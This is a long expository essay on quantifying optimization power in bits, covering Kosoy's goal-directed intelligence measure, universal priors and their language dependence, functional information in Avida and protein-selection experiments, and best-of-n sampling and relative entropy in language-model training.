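A *universal prior* removes this effect by giving more probability to outputs that shorter computer programs can produce. One way to build it is to choose each bit of a program by flipping a coin, then run the program. In a language where no complete program is the beginning of another, a particular program of n bits has probability 2^−n. The probability of an output is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that produce it, and the shortest one usually contributes a large part. A program that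 prints 0 is very short, so the agent scores only a few bits, and a bigger printer hardly changes the score.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, applies this prior to *policies*, which are rules that specify how to act after every possible history of actions and observations. Drawing policies at random avoids giving an agent a high score for one lucky outcome, because a policy's rank depends on how well it would do on average. Calculating that average requires a goal, expressed as a utility function U, and beliefs about the environment, which Kosoy writes as ζ.

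In her definition, a policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are some U and ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, in bits. D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the *relative entropy*, which measures in bits how far the beliefs ζ depart from ζ₀, a universal prior over environments. The definition takes the length of the shortest program that does as well as π and subtracts the bits needed for the goal and the beliefs.

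Kosoy has remarked that if the goal and the beliefs are fixed, this is essentially Yudkowsky's measure with a universal prior as the reference distribution. The two subtracted terms are then constants, and the remaining term is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π, which is roughly minus the logarithm of the probability that a random program does so.

Subtracting the length of the goal allows comparisons between agents with different goals. Suppose a search procedure takes 5,000 bits to write and works for any goal. One copy pursues a goal that takes 100 bits, and another a goal that takes 2,000. If no shorter programs do as well, the complete programs take 5,100 and 7,000 bits, so without the subtraction the second would seem to be the stronger optimizer only because its goal is more complicated. Subtracting the goals leaves 5,000 bits for each, provided that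 both hold the beliefs ζ₀.

It also handles contrived goals, much as minimum message length does. The goal of behaving in exactly a given way takes about as many bits to state as the policy itself, which leaves g near zero. If one instead encodes the policy in the beliefs, by assuming that any other behaviour ends in disaster, the relative entropy term cancels the gain.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a related 2018 approach by Orseau and colleagues, who place the universal prior on utility functions instead of policies. They use this prior to infer from a system's behaviour the probability that it is an agent with a goal and not "just a device".

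### Short programs that optimize well

Since π does at least as well as itself, its intelligence in Kosoy's sense can never exceed the length of its shortest program. A commenter under Kosoy's 2023 research overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, used this fact against a later version of the measure, which Kosoy calls ADAM. A general search procedure needs only a short program, and adding a number to the program can set how long the search runs. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. With the Ackermann function, for example, a few characters can specify a number far too large to write out. The resulting policy would be close to the best possible, yet its score could not be much higher than the length of the search procedure. The commenter did not claim a proof, but the argument is plausible.

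Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said it was why she expected the version without limits on computation to be only a toy model. A realistic version would also count computing time and memory. Her original definition already had such a variant, which adds the logarithms of the running time and other resources, each multiplied by a weight, to the length of the program. She chose logarithms so that a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much to the total as writing n bits into the program. With a weight of 1, a 500-bit program that searches through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities would count as roughly 1,500 bits.

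This answers the objection, but somebody then has to choose the penalties. Kosoy would prefer to base the measure on what she calls a "frugal universal prior". *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a prior that would still favour simple hypotheses and contain realistic models of the world. It should also be feasible to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis, for example in time polynomial in the hypothesis's length. She lists several candidate languages for such a prior and treats finding the right one as an open problem.

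### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, which theorists usually specify by choosing a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. The *invariance theorem* limits the effect of this choice. A program written in one language can run in another if a translator is put in front of it, so the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator, which is the same for every object. Kosoy points out that her measure also changes only by a constant when the language changes.

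The constant can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a chess program has no description shorter than 8 million bits in an ordinary language. Someone can define a new language in which the single digit 0 stands for this program and every other program is written as before with a 1 in front. This shortens the chess program's description to 1 bit. If the reference distribution is based on this language, a random draw produces the chess program half the time, so its score cannot exceed 1 bit.

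Ordinary languages are less contrived, but translators between them still have a length. If that length is 100,000 bits in each direction, two policies that score 150,000 and 120,000 bits in one language could score 60,000 and 110,000 in another, which reverses their ranking. A difference of this size matters little for policies that need billions of bits, but it would exceed most of the scores that people calculate for simple examples. Only policies that no computable policy can match have the same score in every language, and that score is infinite. Such policies are themselves uncomputable, so no actual machine could follow them.

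A measure that omits the logarithm depends even more on the choice of language. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws on informal definitions of intelligence to define it mathematically as an agent's average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. The most intelligent agent on this measure is AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward under the same prior. By 2008, Hibbard had argued in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the measure would be biased unless the choice of universal machine was restricted.

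Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter then showed how bad the bias can be, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever. A universal prior may give this environment a weight of 0.999, as long as it spreads the remaining 0.001 over all the others. Under this prior, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001 out of 1, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

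Changing the prior in this way divides the weight of every other environment by 1,000, which is equivalent to lengthening each environment's program by only 10 bits. An additive constant of 10 bits would hardly affect Kosoy's measure, but it ruins Legg and Hutter's, because an average of rewards depends on the weights themselves and not on their logarithms.

A similar construction, the *dogmatic prior*, can make almost any behaviour look intelligent. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. An AIXI with this prior sticks to the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never departs, it never learns that it would not have been punished. Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal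 prior gives it nearly the maximum intelligence.

One obvious proposal is to allow only natural universal machines. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to identify them. He imagined universal machines simulating one another, with shorter translators being more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but found that none exists. One could also require short translators to and from some reference machine. This would exclude Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior*, which makes every policy equally good for an agent that lives for m steps. That prior scrambles the agent's actions with a random string of m bits, so a translator takes up to m bits. But the requirement would not exclude a dogmatic prior for a simple policy such as "do nothing", which needs only a short translator. Leike and Hutter also note that the requirement only moves the choice to the reference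 machine.

Leike and Hutter's theorems concern a measure of average reward, so they do not refute Kosoy's definition. Both measures nevertheless depend on the choice of language, and a sufficiently strange language can give a particular policy almost any score. Kosoy's measure has the advantage that a reader can detect such a language by comparing it with the original, because erasing a score of a million bits requires a language containing about a million bits that the original did not.

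### A ladder of simpler systems

A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post suggested replacing one big comparison with many small ones. The evaluator would list increasingly capable systems leading up to the one being measured, and score each only against the outputs of the system before it.

The suggestion helps with physical processes, which can get enormous scores under a uniform reference distribution. Freezing a gram of water lowers its entropy by the equivalent of about 10²³ bits, so a freezer would score roughly that much. On a ladder, one compares the freezer with last year's freezers. They all make ice, so the new freezer scores only for what it does better, such as using less electricity. If one in 16 of last year's freezers used no more electricity than the new one, the new one scores 4 bits.

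Testing a few hundred old freezers is enough to measure a step of this size. The ladder therefore replaces one probability that nobody could estimate with several measurable ones. It also helps answer whether a wagon in 1850 took more optimization than a car in 1950, because each vehicle can be compared with what other workshops were making at the time.

However, the scores for each step do not add up to a score for the whole ladder. As the commenter points out, if system B is like the best of N outputs from A, and C is like the best of M outputs from B, C need not be like the best of N × M outputs from A. Suppose A builds only carts. B usually builds carts as good as the best 1 per cent of A's, and once in a hundred attempts it builds a car. C always builds cars of the same quality. B's usual cart scores 6.6 bits against A, and C's car scores 6.6 bits against B. These add up to 13.3 bits,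 but C's score against A is infinite because A never builds cars.

The sum can also be too high. Suppose A is erratic and produces an excellent design once in a thousand attempts. B reliably produces good designs, which A matches once in a hundred attempts, so B scores 6.6 bits against A. But B produces an excellent design only once in a million attempts. If C produces one, C scores 20 bits against B, and the sum is 26.6 bits, although C scores only 10 bits when measured directly against A.

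The choice of rungs matters. Someone could make any new freezer look trivial by comparing it with a prototype from the week before, or impressive by skipping a decade of models. The lowest rung also needs its own reference distribution. Engineers can often accept these limitations, because they want to know whether the new model improves on the current one and don't need a total that starts from loose molecules. The approach is less satisfactory for rabbits, because most of the intermediate animals are extinct and nobody can sample their offspring.

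### One drive, four scores

The proposals can give very different results for the drive to the airport. Suppose that without the friend, the visitor would have taken a taxi, which would have been at least as quick half the time, and that one in four local drivers would have been as quick as the friend. For the universal prior, the policy is a list of ten turns, which takes about 16 bits to write out, plus the bits needed to encode the instruction "follow this list". A route with a pattern, such as going straight on at every intersection, takes fewer bits.

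| Reference distribution | Score of the drive | What facts can settle | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world without the friend | 1 bit | How often taxis are as quick | What replaces the friend |
| The friend turning at random | 15.8 bits | The map of the city | Which skills to forget |
| A universal prior | At most about 16 bits plus a constant | Upper limits on program length, once the language is fixed | The language, and any prices for time and memory |
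| Local drivers, as the rung below | 2 bits | How quick local drivers are | Which drivers make up the rung |

Measurement can settle the most in the first and last rows, where someone can time taxis and local drivers. With the universal prior, people who agree on a programming language have nothing left to dispute about taxis or drivers, but nobody can compute the prior exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Any program that someone does find gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

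The four scores are consistent because each compares the drive with a different alternative. A visitor deciding whether to accept the lift needs the first score. The 15.8-bit score would be useful to her only if she would otherwise choose her route at random.

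## Molecules and language-model samples: two settings with a real random source

Scores for a drive to the airport or a Corolla depend on an imagined sampling procedure, because nobody has ever sampled random drives or random arrangements of a Corolla's atoms. With molecules and language models, the sampling can be done. Chemists can fill a test tube with random molecules and count how many perform a certain function, and anyone with access to a language model can sample answers from it and count how many are correct. Somebody still has to choose what to sample from, but the score can then be measured.

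### Functional information

The biologist Jack Szostak introduced *functional information* in 2003, five years before Yudkowsky's posts, to describe how much information a molecule such as RNA needs for a particular job. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, define it as

I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

where E is a degree of function, such as how tightly a molecule binds its target, and F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that reach at least that degree.

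This is the same measure as the improbability score, with configurations as the outcomes, ranked by degree of function and all equally likely. Hazen and colleagues regard the extension to unequal probabilities as straightforward. A molecule has a score only for a stated function, so an RNA that speeds up one reaction may score zero for most others. The function need not serve anyone's purpose. For ripples in sand, it could be the rate at which they make flowing water lose energy.

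Their first example is a ten-letter message that has to bring a fire brigade to a house at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would probably work, and so would MAPLENMAIN. Allowing for variants, they guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would get a quick response. This guess is hard to improve on because a full test would require sending all 141 trillion strings to fire departments. A fraction of 1,000 in 26¹⁰ comes to 37 bits, although the chapter prints 36.

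Longer strings don't always score higher. Any string that begins with FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST brings the fire brigade. Adding letters at the end multiplies the number of successful strings and the number of possible strings by the same factor, so a successful message never scores more than 103 bits, however long the strings get. In Tyler's example of the prime numbers, the score rose with the size of the range because the target stayed the same size.

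### Random programs and steps in the curve

Avida is a software platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. In a typical experiment, Hazen and colleagues used it to generate ten million random programs, each with 100 to 500 instructions drawn from a set of 26, and recorded which logical and arithmetic operations each program performed. About one in a thousand performed at least one operation, which is an improbability of about 10 bits. Programs with four or fewer instructions never performed any.

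They then ranked programs of 300 instructions by how many times each performed the logical operation NAND. Over most of the range, the score rose smoothly with the number of executions, but it jumped between 48 and 49 and again between 58 and 59. Both jumps reappeared whenever they repeated the experiment. Above 73 executions, they found only isolated programs, which differed from one run to the next. For addition, the first large gap came at 19 executions in programs of 100 instructions, at 39 in programs of 200, at 59 in programs of 300 and at 69 in programs of 500.

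Hazen and colleagues attribute the steps to random programs performing the same task in several unrelated ways, each with its own maximum number of executions. For example, one program for subtraction takes five lines, and another, based on a different kind of arithmetic, takes ten. Suppose that 1,000 programs in the sample reach 48 executions, but nearly all of them use a method that can go no higher, and only 10 reach 49. That one extra execution then adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Counting the 1s in random strings of 100 digits gives a smooth curve instead. Hazen and colleagues leave open whether steps are a general feature of functional information or a quirk of Avida.

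Sampling can measure only the low end of the scale. A program that turns up once in ten million draws scores about 23 bits, while a unique best program of 300 instructions would score 1,410. For very short programs, it is possible to check every one. Adami and C G (2021), in *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations*, work with the complete set of 36,171 self-copying Avida programs of nine instructions. Since there are 26⁹ programs of that length, the ability to self-copy scores 27.2 bits, with no sampling error.

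Adami and C G also connect the formula to Shannon's information theory. If every functional sequence is equally common, functional information equals the entropy of all sequences of a given length minus the entropy of the functional ones. They warn that the fraction of sequences that are functional is usually nearly impossible to estimate. For example, researchers know tens of thousands of variants of HIV protease, a 99-amino-acid enzyme that the virus needs, but all of them come from viruses that survived, so the sample contains no nonfunctional variants to count.

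RNA allows a fairer sample, because chemists can synthesize up to 10¹⁶ random strands at once. Hazen and colleagues summarize a 2004 study by Carothers and colleagues, who found 11 structurally distinct classes of RNA that bind GTP, a small molecule related to one of RNA's building blocks. Strands that bound ten times as tightly were about a thousand times rarer, a difference of about 10 bits. The data show possible steps like Avida's, in which the more elaborate classes are rarer but can bind more tightly, though there were too few classes to be sure.

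### One protein in a hundred billion

The figure that Dembski and Ewert use for proteins that bind ATP comes from an experiment by Keefe and Szostak (2001), reported in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*. They searched 6 × 10¹² proteins, each a random chain of 80 amino acids, for any that bound ATP. They estimated that about one random chain in 10¹¹ does, which gives a score of 36.5 bits. The ASBMB article *Close to a miracle* quotes Szostak as saying of the result that "getting function from randomness is hard."

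At that rate the tube held about 60 binders among 6 trillion proteins, far too few to find by testing proteins one at a time. Keefe and Szostak had attached each protein to the messenger RNA (mRNA) that encodes it, so collecting a protein also collected the instructions for making more of it. In each round they exposed the proteins to a surface carrying ATP, washed away those that didn't stick, and collected those that free ATP then released. They copied the attached mRNA many times and made new proteins from the copies.

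The share of proteins released by ATP rose from 0.1 per cent to 6.2 per cent over eight rounds. Even 0.1 per cent of the original library would be 6 billion molecules, so nearly all the proteins released in the early rounds must have been non-binders that got through by accident. Repeating the selection reduces their share. If a true binder is on average 17 times as likely as a non-binder to get through a round, eight rounds raise the ratio of binders to non-binders by a factor of 17⁸, or about 7 billion, which is enough to increase the binders' share from one in 10¹¹ to about 6.5 per cent. Copying doesn't favour the binders, but without it the few dozen original binders would soon have been lost.

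In the earlier notation, q, the chance that a fresh random chain binds ATP, is still 10⁻¹¹ after the eighth round. The chance p that a protein from the pool binds ATP has risen to 0.062, so the procedure supplied 32.5 bits of active information. Apart from occasional copying errors, these rounds only sorted what was already in the tube, so they are a physical version of best-of-n sampling.

Keefe and Szostak then introduced mutations and continued selecting, making the selection cumulative. Brem (2001) reports in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* that 34 per cent of the pool now bound ATP. The best protein, named 18-19, bound it about 300 times as tightly as its ancestor from before the mutations. If tighter binding added as many bits here as it does for GTP-binding RNA, which nobody has shown, this improvement would add another 25 bits. The total would be about 61 bits,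 whereas the best of 6 trillion random draws typically scores about 43.

The estimate of 36.5 bits is less certain than its decimal suggests. After eight rounds, the pool contained four unrelated families of binders. If each family descended from one protein in the original library, the observed rate is four in 6 trillion, or 40.4 bits. But some binders were probably lost along the way, since so few copies of each existed at the start, and ignoring those losses makes the function look rarer than it is. The published figure could be right if about one binder in 15 survived the procedure.

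Brem raises a problem that could make the measured frequency too high rather than too low. The proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached mRNA to help them hold ATP. The experiment therefore measured how often a protein together with its mRNA binds ATP, and proteins alone may do so less often than once in 10¹¹.

### What a test tube leaves open

The chemist's procedure determines which molecules are in the tube, which avoids most of the disputes over Bertrand's chords and the workshop's cube. But she still has to decide what to put in. Keefe and Szostak chose chains of 80 amino acids, and their result gives no figure for chains of 40 or 200. She can mix lengths, but if every sequence has equal weight, nearly all the chains will be close to the maximum length, as with Tyler's programs.

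"Random protein" has two natural meanings. If all 20 amino acids are equally likely, requiring tryptophan at a given position adds 4.3 bits of improbability. If instead all 61 DNA triplets that code for an amino acid are equally likely, the same requirement adds 5.9 bits, because only one triplet codes for tryptophan. Requiring leucine adds 4.3 bits under the first meaning but 3.3 bits under the second, because six triplets code for it.

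The set of amino acids used in a random search can affect whether it finds anything. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains with Different Limited Sets* describes a search for working versions of SH3, a small protein module that binds other proteins. The researchers made two libraries by randomizing part of the module, using DNA triplets that began with A or G in one and C or T in the other, so that each library used a different subset of the amino acids. Both libraries were random in the ordinary sense, but three rounds of selection raised the share of binders in the first, while five rounds did not in the second.

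Whether a protein binds ATP also depends on the solution and the temperature. Brem reports how strongly 18-19 binds at 4°C and says the protein may depend on zinc. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* adds that 18-19, unlike many natural proteins, stays folded and soluble only with plenty of its binding partner present. The researchers had selected for binding, so their figure of 36.5 bits doesn't cover anything else a cell would require. A later experiment selected for stable variants by keeping only proteins that still held ATP in the presence of a chemical that unfolds proteins.

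These choices are easier to defend than the choice of what to shuffle in a car, because another laboratory can make the same library, use the same solution and either get roughly the same number or show that the number was wrong. Brem's objection about the attached mRNA is a challenge of this kind.

### How easily a function evolves

Hazen and colleagues write that functional information quantifies the probability that a configuration with a given degree of function "will emerge". That is true for one random draw but misleading for evolution, because a population tries only sequences near those it already has. The same chapter derives functional information from all the configurations of a system and contrasts this with the statistics of a population moving over a fitness landscape.

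Two functions can therefore have the same functional information even if one evolves much more easily than the other. Suppose one random protein in 10¹¹ performs each function, so both score 36.5 bits. Many more proteins perform the first function weakly, and a few single mutations can turn a weak performer into a good one, so selection can improve the protein step by step, as the Weasel program does with its phrase. For the second function, proteins either work or do nothing, so selection cannot favour near misses and a working protein has to be found by chance.

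The full curve of score against degree of function is more informative than one point on it because it shows whether weak performers exist and how common they are, but it doesn't show where they are. In Avida, the jump between 48 and 49 executions suggests that one method reaches its limit there, but a program using that method might be one mutation or a hundred away from a better method. Hazen and colleagues note that their picture of separate islands is a simplification. In RNA, sequences with the same function may form a densely connected network that spans the whole space, which would allow a population to move far through it without losing the function.

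The objection rules out inferring from a high score that a function was hard for natural selection to reach, but it leaves the measurement intact. A low score still implies that random sampling alone can find the function. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a useful RNA only ten units long. There are about a million possible strands of that length, so the function can score at most 20 bits, and a modest pool on the early Earth would probably have contained every one of them.

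### A proposed law of nature

Wong, Hazen and colleagues proposed a "law of increasing functional information". It holds that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply it to living things, the chemical elements formed in stars, and a planet's minerals, for which the function can simply be persistence. They argue that all these systems have a vast number of possible arrangements and a process that keeps producing new ones, and that some arrangements survive in preference to others.

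Part of the law follows from the definition. If the outcome space stays fixed and selection keeps configurations with a higher degree of function, the score of what remains cannot go down, because a higher degree of function never scores lower. This is true in general, but it adds little to the assumption that selection keeps the more functional configurations. The empirical claim is that stars, minerals and organisms all undergo selection in the same sense. Wong and colleagues say that the most vocal objections to mineral evolution come from biologists, who hold that minerals cannot evolve.

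Wong and colleagues also count an expanding space of possibilities as a source of increase, and Tyler's objection applies to this part of their law. Suppose that new elements become available and the number of possible minerals grows a thousandfold, while the number that last as long as quartz stays the same. Quartz then gains about 10 bits, although no crystal of it has changed. Such an increase reflects the planet's chemistry and doesn't show that anything works better.

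They acknowledge that functional information cannot currently be calculated for most complex evolving systems, since that would require knowing how well every configuration works. They therefore propose an indirect test. On Titan, Saturn's largest moon, sunlight breaks up methane in the atmosphere and releases hydrogen. They suggest that acetylene on the surface may form graphene, sheets of carbon that store hydrogen well, and that the stored hydrogen may help rebuild methane. Graphene would then help preserve the atmosphere that supplies its ingredients. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for signs of it.

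Finding such a cycle would be good evidence that chemistry without life can sustain itself in this way. It would be weaker evidence for the law, because nobody would have measured functional information before or after. Wong and colleagues answer a related worry by saying the measure's dependence on context is not subjective, since anyone can specify the context objectively. This is right for Keefe and Szostak's tube, but for Titan somebody would first have to list the possible arrangements of carbon on its surface and say how likely each one is.

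### A language model as the random source

A language model builds an answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the user's request and the tokens so far, so asking the same question again draws a new answer at random. The trained model supplies the reference distribution, a test or judge ranks the answers, and best-of-n sampling is the simplest optimizer.

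If a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts, a correct solution scores about 10 bits, and a few thousand attempts are enough to estimate this. Researchers can also compute the exact probability of any single answer from the model, which chemists cannot do for a molecule in a tube. They usually still have to count correct attempts, because a correct solution can be worded in too many ways to add up all the probabilities.

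Just as the chemist chooses the length and conditions, a person sampling from a language model chooses, for example, the wording of the request and the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. If a hint in the request raises the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the same correct solution scores 3.3 bits instead of 10.

### Relative entropy

Researchers who train language models usually record relative entropy, or KL divergence, which Kosoy's definition applies to beliefs. Here it compares the new distribution P with the reference distribution R:

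D(P‖R) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/R(x))

The sum runs over all possible answers x. It is the average number of bits of evidence that an answer drawn from P provides for having come from P rather than R. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Relative entropy has a direct connection to the improbability score. Suppose that an optimizer always produces an answer in the top fraction t of the reference distribution. Inside that target, the reference probability R(x) equals t times R′(x), where R′ is the reference distribution restricted to the target and scaled up to add to 1. Substituting this into the definition gives

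D(P‖R) = −log₂ t + D(P‖R′)

The last term cannot be negative, so guaranteeing an answer in the top fraction t takes at least −log₂ t bits, which is the score of an answer that barely falls within that fraction. It takes no more than that if the optimizer keeps the answers in the top fraction in their original proportions, for instance by drawing repeatedly until one qualifies. Among eight equally likely outcomes, choosing at random between the best two takes 2 bits, which is also the score of the second best.

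An optimizer needs less relative entropy to reach a target only some of the time. To land in the top 1/1024 half the time, it needs at least 4 bits, compared with 10 to land there every time.

For best-of-n sampling on a continuous ranking, the relative entropy has an exact formula. Let u be the fraction of reference answers that rank below the chosen one. A single random draw makes u uniform between 0 and 1, and the best of n draws gives it the density n × u^(n−1). The relative entropy is the average of the base-2 logarithm of this density, which works out as

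log₂ n − (n − 1)/(n ln 2)

| Number of draws | Relative entropy in bits | Expected score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| 100 | 5.22 | 7.48 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 10.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.49 | 20.76 |

With 1,000 draws, the expected score is 10.8 bits but the relative entropy is only 8.5 bits. The lower limit still holds, because it applies to a guaranteed level. Best-of-1,000 guarantees very little, since its winner falls outside the top thousandth 37 per cent of the time. The expected score also starts higher, because a single random draw averages 1.44 bits with zero relative entropy.

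The formula assumes that no two answers tie. With eight equally likely outcomes, the relative entropy cannot exceed 3 bits, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong gives many answers the same score, so the formula overstates how far best-of-n departs from the model, sometimes by a lot.

### Equal departures, unequal optimization

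Relative entropy needs no ranking of the answers, which makes it appealing as a general measure of optimization, but it can therefore be large even when the answers are no better. Suppose a model answers in French once in 1,000 times, and training makes it always answer in French. The relative entropy is about 10 bits. If the judge's ranking doesn't depend on language, the answers rank no higher than before, and the average score is still 1.44 bits.

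Even without such waste, optimizers with the same relative entropy can have different average scores. Best-of-1,000 has a relative entropy of 8.5 bits and an average score of 10.8. An optimizer whose scores follow an exponential distribution, like those in the discussion of p-values, can reach the same average with 6.5 bits, which is the least possible.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton compared best-of-n sampling with *reinforcement learning*, which changes the model itself so that answers with high rewards become more probable. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its outputs to supply the rewards. Reinforcement learning used much more relative entropy than best-of-n to achieve the same amount of optimization. They concluded that relative entropy is inadequate for comparing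 how much optimization different methods have done.

The French example shows how this can happen. Best-of-n only chooses among the model's own answers by rank, so every change it makes depends on the ranking. Reinforcement learning adjusts many numbers inside the model at once, and some of the resulting changes have no effect on the reward. Those changes don't affect the improbability score, which depends only on rank, so it is the better measure for comparing what two methods achieved. Relative entropy measures how much the model's behaviour has changed in every respect, including those that nobody ranked.

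### Rare answers made common

Reinforcement learning resembles Keefe and Szostak's rounds in one respect. The model produces answers, a test rewards some of them, and training makes similar answers more common. In 2025 researchers disputed whether training mainly raises the probability of solutions that the original (base) model already gave occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their reinforcement-trained versions by giving both many attempts at the same problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k was large.

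An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 1/64. It gets 1.6 per cent right on the first try and 98 per cent within 256 tries. Training raises the probability to 0.9 on 80 of the problems and lowers it to nearly zero on the other 20. The trained model gets 72 per cent right on the first try and about 80 per cent within 256 tries. On each of the 80 problems where the probability rose, training supplied 5.8 bits of active information, far less than the 32.5 bits in the ATP experiment.

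In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and got a different result. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model had failed every attempt. This is evidence that long training can do more than sharpen, but a base model that fails every attempt may still have some chance of success. After 256 failures in a row, a success rate of 1 per cent is still fairly plausible, and a solution that rare would score only 6.6 bits.

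An ordinary language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible token some probability, so no finite answer has probability zero. Whether an answer is "already in the base model" is therefore a matter of degree, and it is more useful to ask how many bits training can add. If only a correct final answer is rewarded, and the base model produces one once in 2⁴⁰ attempts, there will almost never be a success for training to reinforce. If easier problems or partial credit provide intermediate steps, training can get much further, as cumulative selection does. The 2025 experiments measured particular training runs on fairly small open models, so neither result sets a limit for reinforcement learning in general.

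All these scores are also measured against a source that earlier training had already optimized heavily. METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL scores 133 bits when letters and spaces are drawn at random. A language model trained on *Hamlet* will complete the line almost every time when given the first half, so the phrase scores close to zero with that prompted model as the reference distribution. Shakespeare, the people who copied him and the model's original training supplied the 133 bits before the first draw, and the score measures only what the optimizer added afterwards.

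## Whether larger gains should count for more

Experiments in test tubes or with language models can measure how rarely random sampling does as well as a given result. But the score depends only on rank, so it doesn't show how much better the result is than the alternatives it beats.

### Ten thousand bits for a small improvement

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Armstrong objected that the score measures how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. He gave the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. He didn't think anyone should fear such an AI.

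Readers replied that this is a fact about the problem. One wrote that if a solution is much harder to find and only slightly better, the universe doesn't allow much optimization in that direction, and that revealing this is a merit of the measure. Another imagined a problem in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. A solution in the better half scores 1 bit, and no optimizer can add more than 0.01 to its value with a further 100 bits.

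The reply is correct, but Armstrong wanted to know which systems could make a large difference. For that he would need both the score and the curve that relates score to value for the problem.

A third reader noted that "a tiny bit better" can mean different things to people with the same ranking. Suppose one investor wants to maximize money and another wants to maximize the logarithm of money. They rank all fortunes the same way, so with the same reference distribution, any fortune gets the same score from both. But they disagree about gambles. Offered either $100,000 or a coin flip between $1,000 and $1,000,000, the first investor takes the coin flip because it is worth $500,500 on average. The second takes the $100,000 because its base-10 logarithm is 5, while the average logarithm for the coin flip is 4.5.

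### A sure 9 and a gamble on 10

Gambles are also a problem for the average score, used earlier to measure an action's optimization power. Suppose random sampling gives an outcome of value 0 with probability 0.5, 9 with probability 0.499 and 10 with probability 0.001. An outcome of value 9 then scores 1 bit, and one of value 10 scores 9.97 bits.

| What happens | Average score in bits | Expected value |
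|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.51 | 4.5 |
| A sure 9 | 1.00 | 9 |
| An even gamble between 10 and 0 | 4.98 | 5 |
| An 11 per cent chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 1.10 | 1.1 |

The even gamble scores about five times as much as the sure 9, although its expected value is only slightly above that of random sampling. The last gamble also scores higher than the sure 9, even though random sampling has four times its expected value.

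This happens because the step from 0 to 9 adds 1 bit, while the step from 9 to 10 adds almost 9 bits. If the best outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the even gamble would be worth 500 and beat the sure 9, but the scores would not change.

### Utilities have no fixed unit or zero

An obvious remedy is to measure the gain in *utility*, a number that expresses how much someone values an outcome. The usual basis for such numbers is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

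Her choices determine this function except for its unit and zero point. Suppose she is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome 90 per cent of the time and the worst otherwise. The middle outcome then lies nine tenths of the way from worst to best. The utilities 0, 9 and 10 express this, but so do 0, 90 and 100, or −5, 4 and 5, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperatures. Ratios of differences are the same on every such scale, so a measure of optimization should depend only on these ratios.

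Simple measures of utility gain fail this test. A commenter on Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) proposed subtracting the average utility of all an agent's options from the expected utility of what it does. If we use the average under random sampling, the sure 9 has a gain of 4.5, but multiplying all the utilities by ten raises the gain to 45.

Altair tentatively proposes comparing the growth of expected utility with its current size. *Optimisation Measures* adapts this to a single action by dividing the gain by the absolute value of the default expected utility. The result is then independent of the unit of utility but still depends on where zero is set. The sure 9 scores 1.0 on the original scale and 0.04 if 100 is added to every utility.

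Dividing the gain by a standard deviation removes both problems. With the standard deviation of utility under random sampling, about 4.5 here, the sure 9 scores 1.0 and the even gamble 0.11 on every equivalent scale. But these scores are no longer in bits, and they don't correspond to any probability.

### Weighting the score by utility

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel try to keep the logarithm while accounting for utility. They want the second best of three outcomes to count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. They replace the share of the default probability that lies in the target, which the ordinary score uses, with the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes in the target, measuring each utility relative to the worst outcome.

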